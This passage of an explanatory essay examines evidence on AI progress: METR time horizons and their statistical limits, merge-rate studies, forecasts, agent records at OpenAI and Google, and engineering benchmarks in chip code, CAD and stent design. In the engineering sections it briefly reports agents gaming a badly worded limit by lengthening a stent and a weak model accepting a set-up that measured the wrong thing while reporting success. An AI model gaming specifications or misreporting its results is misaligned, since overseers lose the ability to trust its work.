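The horizons were less robust. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because the times from successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of a task that some people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger testers, a possible bias that is still untested. If it did, the long tasks would take an average engineer longer than the recorded times, and the true growth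 is faster than the chart shows.

Errors in estimated task lengths create a known bias in the other direction. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It found that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. With errors of that size, the longest estimates are likely to be too high. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR warns against relying on these numbers because the method is so uncertain.

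### Is ten times longer always ten times better?

A straight line on METR's chart suggests that each doubling of the time a task takes humans is an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how difficult each task was for the models, mainly from which models had solved it, and compared that with how long the task takes humans.

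Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models too, but difficulty barely increases between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve that accounts for this flat stretch predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's curve on all 12 measures tested.

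This weakens the early part of the series as evidence of fast progress, because much of the jump from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls in the flat stretch. The later growth, from 40 minutes to 12 hours and beyond, falls outside it. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. So the conversion into human time did not create the steady rise. They warn, however, that there could be another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than 30 hours, which would not be visible in the older data.

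### What does success half the time mean?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about deep learning, raised a different objection after the Mythos Preview result. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus mainly argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He sees reliability as the great weakness of these systems, and a chart based on that threshold doesn't address it.

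On the illustrative curve, a model with an even chance of completing a 12-hour task reaches a 95% success rate only on tasks of about 5 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of 20 seconds. Those two figures aren't measurements, and METR's curve fits very short tasks badly. Even so, a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can take over a day's work unsupervised.

Marcus's case is weaker if he means that reliability hasn't improved. The 80% horizon was about 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and about 4 hours for Mythos Preview. The first figure comes from an older version of the task set, so the tenfold growth is only approximate, but the horizon has clearly grown. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. It expects the same at higher success rates but can't measure them, because that would take a great many very short tasks, and a few broken ones would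 spoil the result. For example, even a perfect model couldn't reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

A model with a 50% success rate can still complete some tasks every time and fail others every time. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more generally: 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

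A model that can do a particular task will often do it again, but an engineer doesn't know beforehand which tasks those are. Running the model again on a task it always fails won't help. A third of the answers would be wrong every time, and without a good test or a careful reviewer, the engineer could mistake them for finished work.

### How much of the growth comes from self-review?

Marcus also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools, such as programs that run and check code, and not from larger models. METR's data can't rule this out, because METR always tests a model together with a scaffold, which it chooses to suit that model and adjusts on a small set of practice tasks.

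When METR moved its tests to different software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both set-ups. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These were the largest changes, about a third in either direction, and some of that is chance. Switching to a different scaffold of similar quality therefore explains very little of a 180-fold rise. But both set-ups let the agent run its code, so the comparison doesn't show how much that ability matters. Without it, a current model presumably wouldn't get very far on a ten-hour task.

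The distinction doesn't affect whether AI can complete more software tasks, since engineers use models with tools anyway, but it does matter for the claim that self-refinement widens the range. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems. An agent that succeeds at this must be checking and revising its work many times, guided by error messages and test results. That fits the optimistic argument fairly well, at least the version that includes outside checks.

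Newer models may also write better code the first time, plan better, or lose track less often over a long session, and each of these would lengthen the horizon even if the models had become no better at reviewing. In training experiments on small models, most of the gain came from better first answers. Opus 5.5's score went down when Kadam's agents stopped to criticise their work between runs. To separate the causes, a researcher could give one model the same long tasks, with the same amount of computing, under three conditions: without running code, with test results, and with test results plus written self-criticism. METR's published series doesn't include such a comparison.

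### How the forecasts fared

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the best model's 50% horizon at the end of the year. It was then about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra predicted 24, with a range of about 15 to 40, because progress might have sped up. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February. By 5 March, Cotra had called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though it might no longer be measurable.

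The January forecast looks too low, and the March one may turn out too high. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 3.6 months from 16 hours in May, it would reach about 60 hours in December. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

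Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts, which many readers had dismissed as hype, were also too slow. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

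Some forecasters expected too much. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the actual score was 75%. It also predicted that models would complete tasks of several months by late 2026, which is far beyond even the extrapolated figures. But some of its critics were hasty. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread took this as strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. No model reached 4 hours that year, but Mythos Preview did a few months later.

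Forecasts of hundreds of hours raise a problem that better data may not solve: Cotra points out that single pieces of software work that long are very hard to find. METR wants each task to be one piece of work, so a thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last. A six-month project is mostly a collection of tasks that take days or weeks, which a team can share out. Agents that are dependable on 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects, with some planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months.

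## Why do some readings of the evidence show a plateau?

METR's time horizons and SWE-bench scores both depend on a program that marks each attempt pass or fail. Some people who see a plateau prefer a stricter standard, such as whether a project's maintainers would accept the code or whether an agent finished a task someone gave it at work. Models do much worse by these standards, but the evidence that they have stopped improving is much weaker.

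### Code that passes the tests but doesn't get merged

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, and either accepted each one or asked for more work and gave their main reason.

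METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. The maintainers may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and they could have remembered the human version from years before.

Reviewers also reject some good code, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided every merge rate by 68%. A model whose patches were acceptable on 34% of the problems would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

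On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the share of problems on which the models passed the tests, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The baseline rests on only 47 patches, and its sampling error alone could put the adjusted gap anywhere from roughly 18 to 30 points. But all three projects had a gap, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged into the project.

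METR also worked out time horizons from the same data, once with the tests as the judge and once with the maintainers.

| Model | Released | Test-passing patches reviewed | 50% horizon, tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
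| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are rough estimates because most SWE-bench problems are of similar length and METR had to extend the curves beyond the data. METR trusts the large difference between the last two columns but not the trend within either column.

Some of the rejected patches passed the tests but didn't fix the reported problem, and some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of these failures varied by model. Opus 4 got barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would have failed the tests with the earlier model were now rejected only for code quality. The merge rate doesn't show that kind of progress. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

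To check whether strict yes-or-no decisions were hiding progress, METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The results hardly changed, so the strictness of those decisions doesn't explain the gap.

The most important limitation is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors usually get comments and try again, and the human patches in the baseline were finished work. METR says its results don't show a fundamental limit, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. That seems likely, because a comment such as "we don't write it this way here" is an outside check that no test suite provides, and the models in RefineBench did far better with guidance.

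Other choices in the study affect its results in different directions. The maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include tests with a change, which helped the agents. They also reviewed patches without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. To save time, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. A small check supported this, since the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 problems. But OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests, so some acceptable patches may never have reached a maintainer.

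The study is good evidence that merge rates are lower than test scores, but much weaker evidence that they are growing more slowly. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. At scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

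Even the larger difference wouldn't produce a plateau. The counts in the table imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year, so METR's trend line for the adjusted merge rates must have risen by about 18 points a year.

### A flat line through five models

From the same study, the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?*, which also appeared on LessWrong, draws the far stronger conclusion that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post uses only the merge rates, which by eye seem to step up around the end of 2024 and then stay level.

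To test this impression, the post compares three curves: a gentle upward slope, a step followed by a level stretch, and a constant. The method, leave-one-out cross-validation, works like this:

1. Leave out one of the five models.
2. Fit the curve to the other four.
3. Use the curve to predict the merge rate of the missing model, and square the error.
4. Do the same for each model in turn and average the squared errors.

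This is generally a sensible precaution. A flexible curve can always be made to match the points used to fit it, but if it has only followed their random scatter, it will predict a left-out point badly.

The average squared error was 0.0129 for the slope, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the constant. The lowest error wins, so the post concludes that merge rates were flat. The square roots of these numbers are easier to interpret, because they give the typical miss in percentage points:

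| Curve | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| Step | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

None of the curves predicts well, and the best is less than 1.5 points better than the worst. With only five models, one unusual result could reverse the curves' ranking.

The method also favours simple curves when there are so few points. A constant has only one number to estimate, and the average of four models gives a fairly steady estimate of it, whereas a sloped line has two, and the release dates make the slope hard to estimate. Four of the five models came out within about seven months of each other. To predict the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method must fit a line to those four and extend it back another eight months, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction.

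Suppose merge rates really rise by 10 points a year, and each model's measured rate is typically 7 points off the trend, partly through luck and partly because models differ. With these release dates, we would expect the slope's predictions to be off by about 10.8 points typically, and the constant's by about 9.6. The constant would predict better, by about the margin in the post, even though the models were improving.

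The post's own results suggest that the comparison is unreliable, because the constant also did better than the step. If that result were right, there would have been no step at the end of 2024, yet the post reports one in the chart and METR describes a large increase from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. If the test missed that change, it is unlikely to detect a smaller one.

The choice of models also affects the trend. Anthropic sold Sonnet as its mid-sized line and Opus as its largest, so the series mixes models of different sizes. GPT-5, which has weak code quality, comes near the end and lowers the trend line. The flat stretch lasts seven months, from February to September 2025. The post's figure of "over a year" also includes the months from then until its publication in March 2026, for which it had no merge rates.

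The post acknowledges this last gap. It mentions claims of another jump after Sonnet 4.5, but says nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for the newer models. The blog's newsletter, Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), says that when something may look slightly like a rising trend, the writer will call it no trend. That is a reasonable way to avoid false discoveries. But the post's headline claim requires showing that there is no trend, and failing to find one in five noisy points does not show that.

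The data are compatible with no growth in merge rates during most of 2025. They are just as compatible with quite fast growth.

### What programmers noticed in late 2025

Many programmers say that the jump came just after METR's sample ended. What follows is testimony, not measurement.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, collects such accounts under the label "November 2025 inflection". In January, Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as slightly better than their predecessors, but by enough to make many harder coding problems manageable. GPT-5.2 came out in December, not November. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, tried to make Opus 4.5 and its successors fail by giving them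 jobs that would have taken months by hand. He reported that the models kept getting the jobs right.

The software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) takes a similar view in *November Inflection*. He gives most of the credit to Opus 4.5 together with Claude Code, the scaffold that Anthropic sells with it. He quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades.

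Many experienced people agree, including some who had been unimpressed before. But a collection with that label will naturally contain people who noticed an inflection. Fowler also mentions that the Christmas holidays gave busy programmers two weeks to try the new models, so some of them may have discovered abilities in December that they could have found in September. Entropic Thoughts objects that people had reported similar leaps throughout 2025, when merge rates showed no such leaps.

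Many of the examples also come from personal projects. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, described finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade. Nobody else has to maintain Ford's website, so the code doesn't need a maintainer's approval. An agent could become very good at this kind of work and still write pull requests that scikit-learn's maintainers would reject.

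METR's time horizons don't show a sudden break in November. The increase from GPT-5's three hours to the five hours Cotra gives for Opus 4.5 is almost exactly what you would expect from a doubling time of 131 days.

Steady progress can still feel like a jump to the person using the tool. Suppose an agent gets a job that would take an hour by hand, and explaining the job and checking the result takes 20 minutes whether or not the agent succeeds. At a success rate of 25%, the agent saves 15 minutes of work on average, which is less than the 20 spent explaining and checking, so it isn't worth using. At 50%, it saves 30 minutes and is worth using. Somewhere between those two rates, a programmer who had given up on agents starts using them every day, and Willison's invisible line may be little more than that break-even point.

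The accounts are decent evidence that agents became more useful to individual programmers after the period METR studied. Someone would have to repeat the merge study with Opus 4.5 and later models to find out whether maintainers noticed an improvement too.

### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

The third case for a plateau uses much newer models and doesn't depend on a benchmark. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from records of agents at work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, agents managed 16-minute tasks at OpenAI and nine-minute tasks at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as high, respectively, and the scenario *AI 2027* was too high by a factor of more than 100.

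Google released figures for a single period. They can show that the level is low, but they contain no trend.

For its September 2026 report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify its researchers' sessions by outcome and by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. The classification left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the rates either way. In November, OpenAI gave exact figures for work that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, these rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

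In these results, agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. So, at least in this range, the length of task they complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

Naam's claim is about the 80% level, where growth from June to October was dramatically slower than the forecasts. Both things can be true. If METR's S-shaped curve passes through OpenAI's two success rates for each month (taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges), it gives these horizons:

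| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, slightly slower than METR's figure of 4.3 months for models since 2023, while the 80% horizon barely changes. This calculation is rough because each curve has only two points and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones.

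Some of those failures may have nothing to do with ability. Suppose 15% of requests are so unclear, or so badly served by the available tools, that no agent could succeed. To reach 80% overall, an agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the rest. On the October curve, the tasks an agent completes 94% of the time are about an eighth as long as those it completes 80% of the time. A modest share of impossible requests can therefore make the 80% horizon look much shorter. Naam's 16-minute figure already corrects for this, and Naam reports that the size of the correction hardly affects the conclusions.

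Defenders of the benchmarks have a stronger reply, which is that hours in the two sets of data aren't comparable, because METR's testers were new to the code and OpenAI's researchers know theirs. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so a job that takes an insider 16 minutes could count as well over two hours on METR's scale.

Dividing by the full factor of ten would shrink the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about three- and fourfold. At one doubling every 4.3 months, those smaller gaps equal seven to nine months of progress. Without any correction, the gap at OpenAI equals almost two years. The true gap is probably between these estimates, since ten is the top of the range. Part of the gap also arises because Naam used extrapolated horizons for comparison. The longest 80% horizon that METR had measured was about four hours, for Mythos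 Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

Lee also notes that at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. This reply supports METR's chart as a measure of what models can do with a clear task. But vague requests are a normal part of office work, so Naam is right to prefer the records for judging how useful models are there.

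Like METR's merge study, though, the records count only what agents do alone, so they miss work that agents complete with human help. In OpenAI's September data, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who corrects an agent once and then gets half a day's work from it may be very satisfied, but the task presumably doesn't count as an autonomous success.

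The trend in the success rate is harder to trust than its level, because researchers keep changing which tasks they give to agents. OpenAI warned that this could explain part of the rise, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

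Something like that may have happened, since OpenAI's researchers did start using agents much more for monitoring. The opposite is also possible, because people who trust an agent more will give it harder problems, which lowers its success rate even as it improves. OpenAI's September report describes a shift towards longer and higher-level tasks. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this effect, but not the part that comes from tasks of the same length becoming harder or vaguer. The cleanest test would be to give the October agents a sample of the March requests.

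Naam's evidence therefore shows that unaided success is much lower than the charts suggest, and makes slower growth at the 80% level plausible for OpenAI. It doesn't support the claim that growth has stopped, and Naam doesn't make that claim. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also accept that progress has been slower than their scenario. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put it at about 65% of the predicted pace on the measures they could quantify. In July 2026, after more results had come in, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

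## Does the same hold for engineering outside software?

Software is unusually easy to test. Designing physical things is harder, partly because the requirements often conflict. A steel column needs enough metal not to buckle, but the specification may limit its weight. A bolt hole a millimetre out of place can make a part useless, and a prototype can take weeks to build.

Engineers therefore try most designs in a simulator first. A simulator can also serve as a model's outside check, but it covers only the effects its makers included.

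### Nine fields of engineering

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks from nine fields. The fields include robotics, building structures, mechanical systems and chips, but also operating systems, which are software. The tasks have no single right answer. For example, many different controllers could keep a heated tank at the right temperature. So a script simulates each design and passes it only if it meets all the stated requirements.

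The best model, o3, passed 34% of the time. All 12 models failed all five tasks on analogue chips. The researchers labelled the failures of three models by hand and found that the most common causes were missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints, while arithmetic errors were rare.

They also let four models revise their designs after seeing the simulation results. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 passed almost 60% after ten rounds, but the models still failed the analogue chips. Fresh attempts would have produced some of that gain. In the main experiment, o3 attempted each task three times independently. It passed all three times on 61% of the tasks it passed at least once. Its average pass rate was 34%, so it must have passed between about 39% and 47% of the tasks at least once. Ten fresh attempts would presumably have solved more.

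The newest models in this test date from the first half of 2025. GPT-4o, about a year older than o3, passed only 16%, so models were improving at the time. The results can't show what has happened since.

### Code for chips

Digital chip design is the closest of these fields to software, because engineers describe the circuit in code, often in a language called Verilog. It also has the best repeated measurements. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents CVDP, a benchmark of 783 problems written by about 35 hardware engineers. For most of the coding tasks, a simulation that the model never sees tests whether the code works. The best model in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the code-generation problems in one attempt.

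Nine months later, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reported 58.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, also in one attempt without tools. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later test seems to have left out three categories that need a commercial simulator and were among the hardest. Its percentages fit a set of 302 problems, close to the 305 that remain without those categories. On the 305, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published scores average about 43%. If that is the right comparison, the best score rose by about 15 points.

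*BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the problems that require code from a written specification. The agents had tools and up to 60 turns.

| Date | Problems | Conditions | Best model tested | Solved | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Without the three categories | One attempt, no tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 43% | Pinckney and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Probably the same categories | One attempt, no tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.6% | Yubeaton and colleagues |
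| June 2025 | Specification to code | One attempt, no tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | Pinckney and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Specification to code | Tools, up to 60 turns | GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.7% | Wu and colleagues |

Part of the rise from 48% to 95.7% comes from easier conditions. Besides allowing tools, Wu and colleagues corrected inconsistent specifications and accepted circuits that took longer than the reference when the task allowed it. But tools alone don't explain the score, since a small Qwen model solved only 4.3% in the same environment. On 60 new and harder tasks, the best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 88.3%.

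Having a simulator doesn't always help. Yubeaton and colleagues found that tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 36.7% to 43.5% on the problems meant for agents, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 47.4% to 42.4% and Kimi K2.5's from 34.1% to 21.7%. With tools, the models also had to find the files and edit them through typed commands, and 39% of Kimi's runs crashed. Clearer step-by-step instructions brought Gemini's score back up to 47.6%.

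In Nvidia's *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an agent running GPT-5.3 used simulator feedback to revise its work until it passed, an approach similar to AlphaEvolve's. The agent solved 24% of the problems in nine CVDP categories in the first round and eventually solved all of them. One category needed a single round and another needed 82.

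That 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same tests guided the revisions and decided the score. Yu and colleagues point this out and recommend hidden tests for the final score. Wu and colleagues hid their reference from the agents, so their 95.7% is more convincing.

Writing working code is also only an early stage of designing a chip. Engineers still have to arrange the circuit on silicon and meet limits on speed, power and area. Yu and colleagues expect feedback on this work to sometimes take days or weeks. In *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for chip layout, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82% on textbook knowledge, but every model struggled to write scripts for the layout tools and to make late changes to a design.

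### Parts that only look right

Mechanical engineers draw parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software. A good CAD file has to have the right shape and change correctly when somebody alters a dimension.

*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one attempt to write a program for each of 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 58% of those broke at least one stated requirement or basic manufacturing rule. In one part, the setting for the radius of a flange (a flat rim) also moved the bolt holes and the base of a cone. At the smallest radius, the stress was three times that in the reference part. A check at a single size could easily have missed this mistake.

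*RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with industrial parts. Depending on the model and input type, 57% to 81% of the programs ran, but the overlap between the solid and the intended shape was only 28% to 54%.

Agents that can run CAD software do better. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks. Some tasks describe a part in words, some also ask for a change to it, and others supply an engineering drawing. Each part gets a score g for its shape and s for its dimensions, both between 0 and 1, and these combine as follows:

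score = 2gs / (g + s)

For example, on a connector with a fork at one end, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.5 for shape and 0.8 for dimensions, which gives an overall score of 0.615. A zero on either makes the overall score zero. The shape score can be too low for a correct part whose surface the agent built up differently from the reference.

Opus 5.5 had the best average in September 2026, 61.0%. Its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 50.9% on the same tasks with the same scaffold, though not necessarily the same version of it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 5 to 15 points, so it is probably real, but it is very uneven:

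| Task | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a part from a description | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| Build a part and then change it | 36.5% | 39.7% |
| Build a part from a drawing | 62.6% | 84.7% |

Someone who saw only the first two rows could reasonably suspect stagnation. All 13 systems scored zero on five of the tasks in the second row.

### Revising a design after a simulation

Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, gave agents 50 written briefs and simulated the results. A finite-element simulation divides a part into many small pieces and calculates how they deform under load. One brief asks for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle, with these requirements among others:

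- The main tubes are 25.4 mm across.
- The stress in the tubes stays below 246.7 MPa in every load case.
- The frame moves by at most 25 mm at the driver's helmet.
- In a rollover, the frame can carry at least 1.5 times the expected load before it buckles.

After each attempt, the agent got a report listing the requirements its design had failed. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5. The first figure is an average calculated from the separate results for single parts and assemblies.

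| Attempts | Average share of requirements met | Designs that met all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 of 50 |
| 2 | 39% | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 60.5% | 9 of 50 |

One round of feedback added an average of 13.4 points across all eight combinations of model and effort setting. More reasoning within a single attempt didn't reliably help, so the simulator's information seems to have mattered more than extra reasoning. But the ten-attempt run also added a planning step, images of the part and, later, more detailed reports. The table compares that run with earlier attempts, not with ten fresh designs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from revision.

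The nine successful designs needed different kinds of fixes. A steel column was too slender at first, and the agent added bracing while staying within the weight limit. A spacecraft panel was strong enough but weighed about 70 kg per square metre, which the agent cut to 4.2. In three other cases the physics was mostly right, and the agent mainly had to supply missing labels or data. The other 41 designs still failed at least one requirement after ten attempts.

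### A stent in fifteen simulations

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the harder problem of redesigning a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. When a balloon expands the stent inside the vessel, its zigzag struts bend at the corners, called crowns, where the metal is most likely to fail. The agent had to lower the strain in the crowns with a design that opened as wide as the original, shortened no more as it expanded and used no more metal. The original was already at the limits for shortening and metal.

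The agent could set about 1,650 values in the CAD model. It had 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original stent, and used the other 14 in six rounds:

1. In the first round it tried three ideas. Much longer struts lowered the strain by 15%, but the stent no longer opened wide enough. Wider crown tips with shorter struts made the strain worse. New edge shapes for all the crowns, with changes to the links between them, lowered it by 24%.
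2. In the middle rounds it kept the third idea and lengthened the struts, first by 13% and then by 21%. The stent ended up only 0.003 mm inside its width limit.
3. In the last two rounds it corrected individual crowns, moving their edges by no more than 0.04 mm. These changes were too small to make a clear difference.

The best design had 32% less strain than the original and met every limit. Three quarters of that gain came in the first round, and later revision added the rest. Tosca, a commercial program for optimising shapes, reduced strain by 10% from the same starting point with the same number of simulations. Starostina and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might have got better results from Tosca with different settings.

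They also checked whether the agent was using the simulation results. They replayed the run after the first round with the results swapped between crowns, and had the agent predict which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. Of its 18 predictions, 14 were among the crowns that the false results ranked worst, and only one was among those that really were. The test was small, but it suggests that the agent used the results and wasn't just relying on what it already knew about stents.

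### What the simulator leaves out

The two-hour simulation left out crimping, in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon before it goes into the body, bending the crowns the other way. Starostina and colleagues put one of the agent's earlier designs through a fuller simulation that includes crimping and damage to the metal. This design had about 25% less strain than the original in the simple simulation, but only 14% less in the fuller one. Its most damaged spot had 63% less damage, but the stent needed about 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring crowns touched when it was fully crimped. The agent could not have detected either problem with the simulation it was using.

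An agent can also satisfy a badly worded limit without improving the design. In early trials, two of three answers made the stent longer, which reduces its shortening as a percentage of its length but not in millimetres. The researchers therefore set the limit in millimetres.

The choice of simulator can even decide which design is best. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026), a language model helped write the engineering model for a line-following robot. An early version of the engineering model produced 24 workable designs. After people corrected its assumptions, partly from experience with real robots, each of the 24 was worse than some other design that was at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

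People still do much of this preparation. For the stent, they wrote the simulation and decided which dimensions the agent could change. When Starostina and colleagues had six models set up a simulation of a simple bar, five got it working in most of their sessions. But the weakest model accepted set-ups that measured the wrong thing, and it reported success.

Structural engineers have a similar reason to keep the checks separate. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) uses a simulator and a building-code checker that the language model can't influence. Models can already do some structural calculations reliably. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), a group of agents was over 90% accurate on each of 20 frame problems. But those agents analysed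 frames that somebody had already specified, which is a much narrower job than designing a building.

Successive models have been tested on the same or similar problems in chip code and CAD, and they improved in both, though unevenly in CAD. The evidence on structural design and on revising mechanical parts after a simulation comes from a single point in time, so it can't show whether models are improving or stagnating.

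## What does engineering involve besides implementation, and can models do it?

Before GPT-6 Astra could redesign the stent, people had to decide what to minimise, which limits mattered and which dimensions the agent could change. Critics who say implementation is only part of engineering have this sort of work in mind. Their argument is much older than language models, and its best-known version comes from Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina.

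### Brooks's argument

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, separates two kinds of difficulty in building software. Essential difficulty comes from deciding exactly what the software should be: what data it keeps, how its parts relate and what it does in every case. Accidental difficulty comes from expressing those decisions in a programming language and making them run on a particular machine. ("Accidental" is Aristotle's term for something that isn't inherent. It doesn't mean that anything went wrong.) The argument goes like this:

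1. Every software project involves both kinds of work.
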